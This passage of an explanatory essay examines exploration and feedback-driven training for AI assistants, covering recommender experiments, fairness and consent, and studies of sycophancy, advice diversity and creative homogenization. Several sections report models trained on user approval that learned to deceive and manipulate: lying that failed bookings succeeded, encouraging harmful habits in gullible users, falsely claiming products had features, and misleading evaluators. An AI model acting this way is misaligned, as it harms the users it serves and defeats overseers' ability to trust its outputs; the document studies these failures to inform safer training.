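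To prevent this leak, the Google researchers divided the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users might see only a particular 5% of the videos. One group got the usual recommendations, while in the other the system reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos. A video stopped qualifying for these slots after a set number of positive interactions. The researchers then counted the videos that went on to succeed without help. Over three months, the system with reserved slots had about 50% more videos that passed 10,000 positive interactions, with similar increases at one million and ten million.

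A second experiment tested whether catalogue size matters to viewers. For four weeks, the system hid a random part of the catalogue from some users. The number of "satisfied daily active users" fell, and the decline grew with time and with the share of videos hidden. Su and colleagues infer that exploration improves users' long-term experience by enlarging the catalogue. They acknowledge that the relationship may hold only within some range and that the benefit of more videos may level off.

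In a third, six-week experiment, the researchers used a form of Thompson sampling to rank videos. Positive interactions with recent videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics. The number of satisfied daily active users also rose, but a model estimated satisfaction by predicting how people would answer a survey, so this measure is also a proxy.

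A language model can also suggest where to explore. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a short-video platform that used a language model to propose topics a user had never watched. The model based each new topic on two of the user's existing interests, and a conventional recommender chose videos within it.

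The researchers first tried to improve the suggestions with RLHF, but the model collapsed. After 5,000 training steps, only 2% of its answers followed the required format, down from more than 99%, and it kept suggesting a few popular subjects such as cats and the band BTS. The researchers then divided the work between two models. One, sampled at a high temperature, produced five times as many suggestions as the system needed. The other picked those that users were most likely to enjoy, based on how many earlier users had reacted.

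In live tests, the combined system showed a larger share of videos on unfamiliar topics than any other production recommender in the comparison. People also played and finished more of the recommended videos, and engaged with more topics, than with the earlier version, which lacked the second model. The gain in topics was larger for the most active users. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second model may fit these users' tastes better because they supply more of the feedback.

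The results show that exploration can increase engagement in a real product, but there are reasons to doubt that it would do the same in an assistant. The studies measured viewing, completed videos, active users and predicted satisfaction, none of which shows whether people were better off for having watched. A viewer who dislikes a video loses a few seconds and immediately gets another, whereas a person who asks an assistant about a tax return usually gets one answer and may act on it.

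Some of the benefit on the video platform also came from its creators. Creators in the exploring group produced more videos that became successful, so the gap between the groups widened over time. An assistant writes its own responses and has no creators to encourage, so the benefit is narrower. Exploration can still reveal that some kinds of response work better than expected.

Feedback on assistants may also be too scarce for quick learning. If hearts were as rare as they were at Meta, each version would need about 230,000 responses, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 28% rise in hearts. Testing many small variations this way would require very high traffic or a more frequent signal.

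An A/B test can favour the wrong algorithm even with enough traffic. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) analyses experiments in which both versions train on the same pool of feedback. If only one version explores, the other can learn from its trials without the poorer results that exploring can bring. The paper shows mathematically that the winner of the test may then not be the version that would do better if everyone used it. A company that trains two versions of an assistant on pooled clicks would face the same problem.

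### Who bears the cost

In the worked example, the users in the trial bear the whole risk of losing 10 thumbs-up, while 270 of the 300 possible gains go to later users. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a burden that future users impose on the current one.

The conflict can exist even when exploration is a good decision overall. Suppose the developer thinks B has a 10% chance of being the better response. B's expected rate of thumbs-up is then 4.4%, compared with 5% for A, so B is the worse choice for anyone who receives it. The trial still has an expected gain of 21 thumbs-up across all 10,000 conversations. The chance that B is better would have to reach 25% for B's expected rate to match A's.

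Exploration may also burden some groups more than others. Raghavan and colleagues give the example of an app that directs drivers across a river with two bridges, whose travel times are unknown. Of 10,000 drivers, 9,500 belong to the majority and can use only the top bridge. Of the 500 in the minority, 475 can use only the bottom bridge and 25 can use either.

The app quickly learns how long the top bridge takes, because almost everyone crosses it. An algorithm that favours uncertain options will therefore send the 25 flexible drivers over the bottom bridge to learn more about it. If the top bridge is faster, the majority's presence makes them lose time, because an app that served only the minority would have known the bottom bridge better and sent them over the top one. If the bottom bridge is faster, the majority's presence helps them. The paper proves that no algorithm can always do about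 as well for the minority as the better of two arrangements, serving everyone or serving only the minority.

The harm in this example is real but tiny. In the proof, the difference between the bridges shrinks as the number of drivers grows, because a large difference would soon become obvious. With 10,000 drivers, the difference is 0.01 on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1, so the 25 flexible drivers could lose at most 0.25 in total. The example shows that exploration can burden a minority even when everybody wants the same thing, a short journey. It gives no estimate of how often this happens in a real product or how much harm it does there.

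Assistants could produce a similar pattern. If an algorithm explores where it has the least data, it will probably experiment more on people who write in less common languages or make unusual requests. These users may gain the most from what it learns, but they also receive more of the bad responses.

Deliberate exploration is sometimes unnecessary. Raghavan and colleagues also prove that if users' circumstances vary enough at random, a greedy algorithm does nearly as well as any other, and the harm to the minority almost disappears, because the variation provides the information that exploration would otherwise have to supply. The proof assumes a simple linear relation between each option's features and its reward, so it offers limited reassurance about an assistant, where varied prompts will not reveal much about religious replies if the assistant never writes one.

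*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* examines how groups should share the burden of exploration. It gives the example of a clinical trial, where some patients receive an inferior treatment and others benefit from what is learned. The paper applies the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from economics that picks the division with the largest product of the parties' gains. If one group would gain almost nothing, the product is small, however much the others gain. To apply this to an assistant, a developer would first have to identify the groups and find a better measure of their gains than clicks.

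### Consent and the stakes of a prompt

Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting*, assess systems that automatically experiment on users against three principles of research ethics: respecting people's autonomy, minimising their risk, and distributing the risk fairly. They warn that some common safeguards may not work well for such systems. For example, a review board can examine a planned test of two versions, but there is no fixed plan to examine when an algorithm chooses a new pair of responses for every prompt.

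*Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation* argues that even tests meant only to improve a technical system, including automated explore-exploit algorithms, are increasingly experiments on humans, because they systematically vary what users experience. Yet companies seldom ask users' permission for a particular test. *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study and Fail to Study Their Customers* observes that most of what companies do to learn about customers lacks the specific, voluntary and informed consent typical of academic research.

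A company that refuses to experiment still faces the ethical problem. A post from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center (2015) describes an "A/B illusion", the tendency to see risk in an experiment but not in an untested change that powerful people impose on everyone. It argues that testing A against B without consent can sometimes be more ethical than giving everyone A on a hunch. If a developer has no evidence that the secular reply consoles people better than a religious one, giving it to every mourner also risks giving them the worse reply, and nobody will learn which is better.

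This argument is strongest when neither response looks better for the person who receives it. It is weaker in the worked example when B has only a 10% chance of being better, because the developer then gives some users a response it expects to be worse for the sake of others, and those users have a stronger claim to be asked first.

An opt-in setting would let people agree once to receive experimental responses. But the volunteers may differ from other users. They might be enthusiasts who enjoy testing new technology, while someone who has just suffered a loss is unlikely to look for the setting. Showing two responses side by side makes the experiment visible and lets the user keep the better one, but reading both takes longer, and some people will be in no state to compare them.

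How much consent matters depends on the prompt. An unusual suggestion for a café's name can do little harm, and the owner can judge it at once. An experimental answer about a child's medicine dose could cause an injury that no amount of later positive feedback would offset, and the parent might not be able to spot the error. A sensible policy would therefore limit live exploration to responses that have passed checks for accuracy and safety, and exclude prompts where a plausible mistake could do serious harm.

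For those prompts, developers can pay people to compare responses. Paid raters know they are taking part in a test and don't act on the advice, so regret during the trial hardly matters. An algorithm can therefore choose the most informative pair even if both responses are poor. If the saving in the DeepMind simulations also held for human raters, 20,000 comparisons might replace 200,000, which would make expert raters more affordable.

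Raters can't replace users entirely, because they can only guess whether a condolence would comfort the person who wrote the message. A developer could have raters remove the bad replies, then show the rest to users who have agreed to take part.

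## What exploration finds when approval and welfare differ

The argument for letting an assistant explore has four premises:

1. Some responses outside the assistant's current habits would serve users better than the ones it gives now.
2. An assistant that varies its responses will produce some of these better ones.
3. Users' feedback will reveal which ones they are.
4. Training on that feedback will make them more common.

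Better responses probably exist wherever training has narrowed an assistant's range, unless the question has one right answer and the assistant already gives it. For example, an assistant that gives every mourner the secular reply no longer gives a reply that 30% of them would prefer.

Whether exploration finds the better responses depends on how rare they are. If the current policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing one, a developer who samples 1,000 responses has less than a 10% chance of seeing one. Sampling more widely improves the odds but also produces more bad responses, so the developer needs a way to tell the better responses from the bad ones.

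Training is very good at making approved responses more common. The DeepMind algorithm needed only a tenth of the usual comparisons to do this, and the models that Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned adopted the favoured side well before finishing one pass through the training data. Such methods will spread a harmful response just as efficiently if users approve of it. The argument therefore depends on whether feedback reflects what is good for users.

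### Three replies about a candle shop

Suppose a woman plans to spend her savings on opening a candle shop and asks an assistant what it thinks. A plain reply lists general points about running a shop. A better one points out that her budget leaves out the rent. A flattering one calls the plan brilliant and urges her to sign the lease. The table gives invented figures for how often users like her give each reply a thumbs-up and how much it helps or harms them on average, on an arbitrary scale.

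| Reply | Approval | Welfare per user |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5% | +1 |
| Better | 8% | +3 |
| Flattering | 12% | −2 |

At present the assistant always gives the plain reply, so a developer who trains on thumbs-up can find the other two only by exploring. A developer who does explore keeps the flattering reply, which has the highest approval.

The next table covers 10,000 users. A developer who explores tries each reply on 1,000 users, then picks one for the remaining 7,000.

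| Strategy | Thumbs-up | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the plain reply | 500 | +10,000 |
| Explore, then keep the reply with the most approval | 1,090 | −12,000 |
| Explore, then keep the reply with the best outcomes | 810 | +23,000 |

Exploring for approval left users 22,000 points worse off than if they had all received the plain reply, although it worked well judged by thumbs-up alone. It earned 110 fewer thumbs-up than flattering everyone from the start would have, whereas never exploring earned 700 fewer.

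Exploration would have helped if it had found only the better reply. Thumbs-up ratings correctly rank that reply above the plain one. Giving each to 1,000 users before settling on the better one would have produced 28,000 points. Approval becomes misleading only once the search reaches the flattering reply, which is more likely with a wider search or a faster algorithm. Version 12 of Meta's companion model had high reward scores but no gain in engagement, which suggests that a signal can fail in this way after working well for some time.

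If the developer contacts the users three months later and finds out how their shops are doing, the flattering reply drops from first place to last, and the developer keeps a better one. The experiment still exposes the same 3,000 people to the same three replies.

### Learning to manipulate simulated users

The candle shop is invented, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration that training on approval can lead a real model to give such replies. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and created four kinds of conversation. In the first, users tell a chatbot therapist that they want to give in to a harmful habit such as drug use. In the second, they ask the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails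 and only the assistant can see the error. In the third, they ask whether to try something risky, and in the fourth, they ask political questions that reveal their opinions.

Language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers collected the conversations with especially high or low ratings and trained the assistant to imitate the highly rated ones and avoid the poorly rated ones. The training method, a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply.

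Within a few rounds, the assistant was encouraging harmful habits, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreeing with extreme political views. The starting model had done little of this, apart from some agreement on politics and some poor advice on risky actions. The assistant explored only through ordinary random sampling, so a narrow policy protects users less than the candle example suggests. Some samples are slightly more flattering than others and earn slightly better ratings. Training makes responses like these more likely, and the next round samples from the updated model.

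Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods, "especially with better exploration", to make the manipulation more effective. They did not test this, but it follows from the reasoning in the candle example, since a better search finds the most approved reply sooner.

Another experiment tested what happens when few users reward harm. In the therapy conversations, some simulated users had background details implying that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and only these users approved of harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of the total, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while it gave the rest appropriate advice. It scored the same as before training on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

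Filtering the training data with GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful often reduced harmful behaviour. But in the booking conversations, the assistant stopped lying about the ticket and started talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the models' scores on the safety tests but did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations. A developer who checks responses before exploring with live users faces the same difficulty, because the check removes only the flattery it can detect, and training then favours whichever remaining replies users approve of.

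The users in the study were simulated. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble and instructed these users to reward harmful replies, which they concede was unrealistic in places. The results show what a model can learn if some people reward harmful replies, but not how many people do. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from humans. In that study, models trained with RLHF learned to mislead evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

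### When RLHF amplifies sycophancy

A later mathematical analysis identifies when this kind of drift should occur. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define sycophancy narrowly, as agreeing with a false belief that the user's message expresses or implies. Suppose users write that antibiotics cure colds, and the reference model agrees with a share $p$ of them. Under the optimal RLHF policy, the share rises or falls by

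$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}}-m_{\text{correct}})}{Z}$$

Here $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's agreeing responses, and $m_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over the responses that correct the user. As before, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

Agreement becomes more common only if $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the larger average. The size of the change also depends on $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero when the reference model almost always corrects the user. Suppose 55% of raters prefer agreement to correction and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time, the optimal policy agrees 65% of the time. If the reference model agrees 0.1% of the time, the optimal policy still agrees less than 1% of the time.

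When the starting model gives the correct answer a very high probability, training therefore has few agreeing responses to amplify. Making the starting model's responses more varied can weaken this protection. If the starting model agreed 5% of the time instead of 0.1%, the optimal policy would agree 28% of the time.

The reward gets its bias from the raters. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley-Terry model can represent the raters' choices, the effect of weak training depends on the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one. Agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds. Suppose 55% of raters choose the agreeing response in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% do in the tenth. The average log-odds are then −0.11, and the learned reward favours correction. Strong training can reverse this result, because a few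 agreeing responses with very high rewards can dominate the average of $e^{r/\beta}$.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions and added signs that the user believed a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the responses that agreed had the higher average score.

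They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the model more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and more truthful on the others. If a model flatters 1% of the time and the reward model ranks flattery highest, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses produces flattery about 15% of the time, and choosing from 100 produces it about 63% of the time. But the reward favoured correction on most of the prompts tested, so the same search would improve the answers to those prompts.

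Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that training will produce more sycophancy when users rate responses to their own prompts than when independent annotators rate them. A user who believes that antibiotics cure colds may reward a reply that agrees, whereas an annotator may know better.

Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level in the reference model. In the antibiotics example, this penalty is 0.20, which cancels the reward advantage of agreement, so the model would still agree 20% of the time, as the reference model does. The method requires a reliable way to tell when a user is wrong and when a response endorses the mistake. That is feasible for antibiotics but much harder when the question is whether a candle shop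 will succeed.

### Using random variation to measure welfare

These results are a reason to distrust approval as the measure of success, but not to stop varying responses at random. Assigning responses at random is also the best way to learn how they affect people, provided the developer records how people fare afterwards instead of what they click.

Without random assignment, cause and effect are hard to separate. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. But some of these users may have turned to a chatbot because their social lives were already getting worse. The researchers corrected statistically for users who did not return, but that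 does not rule out this explanation.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported one of the first large randomised trials of chatbot use in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

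People used the chatbot longest when it had the engaging voice, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Among people who used it for the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those with text. This suggests that a more engaging assistant is not always worse. However, the voice itself changed how long people talked, so those who talked equally long in the two groups may have been different kinds of people, which weakens the comparison.

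Heavier users ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and spent less time with others. But Fang and colleagues let participants choose how much to use the chatbot beyond a daily minimum, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Average loneliness and contact with other people both fell during the study, but there was no group without a chatbot, so either change could be seasonal. People assigned to personal topics became slightly lonelier than those with a free choice of topic, but less dependent on the chatbot, so a developer who wanted to maximise welfare would have to decide which mattered more.

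Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a Llama model's internal activity to make five versions that differed in a single trait, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They randomly assigned these versions to 2,028 British adults, who talked to them every weekday for four weeks.

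In the first conversation, people rated the friendship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The friendship-seeking versions were never noticeably more helpful and had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. But people became more attached to them and more interested in having an AI companion in future. A developer who compared the versions after one conversation would overestimate how much users would like the friendship-seeking ones a month later. Training on such ratings could also change what people ask for next, since the friendship-seeking versions increased demand for similar assistants. The most engaging version was only moderately friendly, so testing just the two extremes would have missed it.

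The closest match to the three replies is a study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. For three weeks, those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day. Participants rated the sycophantic assistant more helpful and more understanding than the neutral one, but those who used it ended up less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three assistants without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

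Both ratings and choices therefore favoured the assistant with the slightly worse outcome. Unlike the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, this trial included a neutral version. But the difference in satisfaction was only 0.19 points, on a measure the researchers had registered as exploratory. They found no difference in time spent with other people or in intellectual humility. The trial supports the direction of the effect in the candle example, but not a harm as large as the invented −2.

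Other trials from 2026 show that ratings and simple before-and-after comparisons can easily mislead. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people make a donation decision, with real incentives, after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. People found the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the groups. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people sought relationship advice from an assistant on five consecutive days. Their views of its competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it was personalised. A developer who had tested only the personalised versions might have credited personalisation with those changes.

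### Feedback after the consequences

Outcomes can also guide training directly. A user who rates advice immediately is predicting how it will turn out, and an assistant can make that prediction more favorable with false promises. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore collected ratings after the rater had seen a simulated result, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*).

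The main test was an online shop where the assistant knew the features of three products and the customer did not. A larger language model played the customer, who questioned the assistant and decided whether to buy. In one version of the training, the customer rated the assistant immediately. In the other, the customer first learned whether the product met the customer's requirement, which a false promise from the assistant could not change.

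The version given ordinary training learned to mislead customers. When a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution and none of the three televisions had it, this version claimed that two did. The version trained with hindsight replied that none did. As ordinary training went on, satisfaction ratings rose while customers' actual results got worse.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of training on 200 people, who were shopping for a product with a required feature. The researchers gave a score of −1 for buying a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

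| Feedback used in training | Immediate rating (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Purchase score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| With hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have shown no clear difference between the two assistants. Among people who used the ordinary version, immediate ratings were no longer significantly correlated with how well the purchase turned out, but among users of the other version they were. Training on the ratings may have made them less informative.

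A product either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, so the outcome was easy to simulate. The researchers acknowledge that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate methods. No current simulation could confidently predict how a bereaved person will feel a month after reading a condolence, so a developer would have to ask the person.

By a standard calculation, surveying about 400 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found on social satisfaction. Detecting a 28% rise in hearts would take roughly 230,000 responses per version.

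It is hard to get honest answers from a representative group of users. Suppose the flattering reply leaves 40% of future shop owners 4 points better off and 60% of them 6 points worse off, for an average of −2. If half of the better-off owners answer a follow-up survey but only a tenth of the worse-off owners do, the average among those who answer is +1.7, and flattery appears to beat the plain reply. To limit this bias, a developer can choose a random sample in advance, follow up with people who don't reply, and check whether response rates differ between versions.

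If survey results feed into the training reward, the assistant can learn to get users to report satisfaction instead of helping their shops succeed, so it is safer to use the results only for decisions about what to release. Even then, some people will report that harmful advice helped them, as the users who lost money over conspiracy theories probably would have. The survey therefore needs to cover facts that don't depend on the user's opinion of the advice, such as whether the shop is still open.

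## When varied responses help the people who receive them

Varied responses could help users even if the developer learns nothing from them, because many requests have more than one good answer. Someone who asks for a riddle twice probably wants two different riddles, though someone who asks twice for the boiling point of ethanol wants the same figure both times.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight types and specifies, for each type, what would make two responses meaningfully different to a user.

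| Type of request | Example | Meaningful difference |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe die | Another number |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Another method |
| Open design problem | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | Another strategy |
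| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Other creative elements |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Another view |

To check these definitions, 22 people labelled 105 pairs of responses as the same or different. Half used their own judgement and half saw the definition for each type of request. The two groups' majority labels correlated at 0.90, so the definitions seem close to people's own judgement. But they judged only whether responses differed, so the study does not show whether anyone benefits from the difference.

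### Facts and calculations

When a question has only one correct answer, varied answers mean that some people receive a wrong one. Jain and colleagues sampled five responses to each such question. Higher temperatures and general instructions to vary the response produced about two different answers on average. When the instructions specified which differences were appropriate for the type of request, the three large commercial models kept to a single answer.

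Variety in the explanation can still help. A student who asks how many divisors 196 has could get a list (1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 28, 49, 98 and 196) or a calculation. Since 196 is 2² × 7², a divisor can contain zero, one or two 2s and zero, one or two 7s, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 divisors. With both methods, the student can check one against the other and learn a technique that works for larger numbers. Someone who only needs the answer would find the second method a distraction. In the experiment, general requests for variety did not produce different methods, but instructions that specifically asked for different methods produced two or three.

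### Drafts and lists of ideas

Suppose a man asks for a poem for his mother's seventieth birthday and finds the first draft too sentimental. A second draft gives him a real alternative if it changes the tone or central image, but not if it just rewords the first. A draft that changes his mother's age is also different, but it is useless to him. If a stranger makes the same request and gets a different poem, that doesn't help him unless he can see it.

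A list gives the user several options at once. If someone asks what to cook with lentils and carrots, and each idea has an independent 20% chance of appealing to them, a list of five different ideas has a 67% chance of including at least one they like, compared with 20% for five versions of the same soup. Adding a recipe that requires chicken would make the list more varied but no more useful to someone with only lentils and carrots.

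Assistants supply less of this range than groups of people do. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reanalysed five datasets and found that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less diverse than human ideas in all of them, although the gap varied enormously. These are old models, and the human ideas came from many people. A cook working alone has no group to consult, so even a fairly narrow list may contain something they would not have thought of.

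Variety may also reduce quality less than some measurements suggest. Jain and colleagues found a large trade-off between the two when they measured variety by vocabulary and quality by a reward model. The trade-off almost disappeared for GPT-4o when they counted only meaningful differences and had language models grade responses against a checklist written for each prompt. Models produced the quality scores in both cases, so human readers may disagree with the scores.

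### How each writer can gain while the group loses variety

An early experiment tested what happens when many people use AI for the same creative task. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story. One group worked alone, another could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had access to AI.

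Readers rated stories by writers with access to one AI idea 5.4% more novel than stories by unaided writers, and stories by writers with access to up to five ideas 8.1% more novel. Ratings of usefulness, which covered how suitable and publishable a story was, rose by 3.7% and 9.0%. The benefit went mainly to writers who had scored low on a creativity test that asked for ten words as unrelated as possible. When these writers had access to five ideas, readers rated their stories about as highly as those of the most creative writers, who gained little. Writers with access to AI did not rate their own stories any higher.

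The stories written with access to AI were also more alike. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea raised a story's average similarity to the rest of its group by 0.87 points. This increase was clear but modest, about a tenth of the range of scores among stories written without AI.

Each writer compares the AI's idea with what they would have written alone. The idea can be new to each of them and still be much like the ideas the others receive, because they all use the same model. Doshi and Hauser found that writers anchored on the ideas they received. The researchers compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each person has a reason to do something that leaves the group worse off if everyone does it. A writer who stops using the AI gets a lower-rated story and adds almost no variety to the collection as a whole.

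The experiment showed that AI assistance made individual stories better and more alike, but not that the group was worse off. Each reader saw only six stories, chosen at random. The experiment did not measure whether people who read many AI-assisted stories would tire of them or still prefer them because each one is better.

Later research has mostly found the same pattern. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with a total of 8,214 participants. People with AI help produced work that was 0.27 standard deviations more creative, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. The two figures measure different things, so the larger one does not mean that the loss outweighs the gain. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or older models.

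In many of these experiments, people could use AI in only one way, such as requesting an idea. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, let people converse freely with GPT-5 mini. In two trials, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera, half of them with the assistant. AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than unassisted ones in 19 of 28 comparisons based on embeddings, even though participants' editing had restored much of the variety. The assistant's first full drafts, many of which began with "I woke up", were 43% more similar to each other than the texts people submitted.

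Jo and Raghavan also offered some participants a bonus for originality and others one for technical quality. Among people who used AI for the sales pitches, the originality bonus led to more varied texts on six of seven measures, but modestly lower technical quality. It had no clear effect in the smaller story trial. People who kept little of the assistant's wording wrote stories about as varied as those written without AI. But they chose how much to keep, so they may have been more independent writers to begin with.

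In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) repeated the Doshi and Hauser experiment but deliberately varied the AI's ideas, which none of the experiments above had done. They invented ten writers with different backgrounds and tastes, including a comedy enthusiast from the Caribbean, and had GPT-4o write 30 plots in the style of each. Participants received ideas drawn at random from these 300 plots.

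The convergence did not appear in the replication. Stories by people with access to these ideas were slightly less alike than unaided stories, by 0.49 points with one idea and 0.36 with up to five, but both differences could be due to chance. Wan and Kalman acknowledge that the experiment, with only 97 stories, was too small to rule out a modest effect. A standard calculation suggests that chance alone is unlikely to explain the contrast with the original result, but the replication also used a different model, which may have contributed.

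Few experiments directly compare people who receive varied responses with people who receive uniform ones. Wan and Kalman come closest, but they had no group that received uniform ideas, and they analysed the similarity and vocabulary of the stories, not their quality. Their study suggests that developers can avoid convergence, but it did not test whether doing so benefits the writers or their readers.

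Convergence also does not always increase over time. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed stories through repeated rounds in networks of people, AI models, or both. Diversity declined in the AI-only network but rose in the mixed one, which ended with the most varied stories.

How much varied responses help an individual user depends on whether other people's results affect theirs. The man with the birthday poem loses nothing if a thousand other mothers receive similar verses, but an applicant whose admissions essay resembles hundreds of others is worse off because the reader sees them together. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared language models with people in games that rewarded matching answers and games that rewarded different ones. The models did clearly worse than people when different answers were rewarded. Telling each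 model that it was playing for a person with a particular age, job and background made its behaviour more human but did not close that gap.

### Personal advice

Suppose three people ask an assistant whether to lend money to a brother who has asked again. The first has already decided to refuse and needs support. The second has ignored signs that the brother is in serious trouble and needs someone to point them out. The third wants to lend the money and needs a written repayment plan. Good advice would be different for each of them, but an assistant that chose its approach at random would often challenge the person who needed support.

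Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of variety in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*. They classified advice by whether it soothes or challenges, and by whether it helps people face reality and make their own decisions. A "Healer" reply soothes and a "Stoic" reply challenges, and both help people in this way. An "Enabler" comforts people without helping them think, a "Doomer" is harsh and offers no way forward, and a "Technician" gives neutral, practical help.

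The researchers compared popular human replies to 1,280 Reddit posts with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Between 91.3% and 99.8% of the models' replies were classified as Healer, compared with 46.2% of the human replies. The effective number of approaches was 3.87 for people and at most 1.45 for any model. A language model classified the replies, and the size of the gap depended on which one the researchers used, but the gap was in the same direction with every classifier.

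They then trained a small Olmo 3 model to imitate the human replies. This made its replies as varied as the human ones but made the advice worse. When the human reply had been a constructive challenge, 57% to 68% of the imitations were Doomer replies. In a blinded comparison, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked each imitation model above the original about a quarter of the time, whether they judged what the advice seeker would want now or what would help later.

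Sampling more replies from the original model would not have worked either. Six attempts produced at least one constructively challenging reply in only 7.9% of the situations that called for one, compared with 97.2% for supportive replies. Yet the model's internal activity contained information about which approach was suitable. A simple classifier that read this activity before the model replied identified the right approach 65% of the time, averaged over the three constructive ones, while the model's replies matched it 31% of the time.

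The most successful remedy separated the choice of approach from the wording. Kumar and colleagues used human replies to guide the model as it wrote its own advice, and trained it on the versions whose approach was closest to the human one. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded the quality of the advice. The resulting model pushed back in 51% of the cases where a judge model rated pushback as warranted, and in 6.4% of the other cases.

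A second group of 159 raters compared this model with the original. They ranked the new model higher 49.5% of the time for immediate preference and 56.3% of the time for how much they expected it to help in the longer term. A developer who looked only at immediate preference would have seen no improvement. The raters also considered the new model's advice somewhat more harmful, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, although the judge models had predicted less harm.

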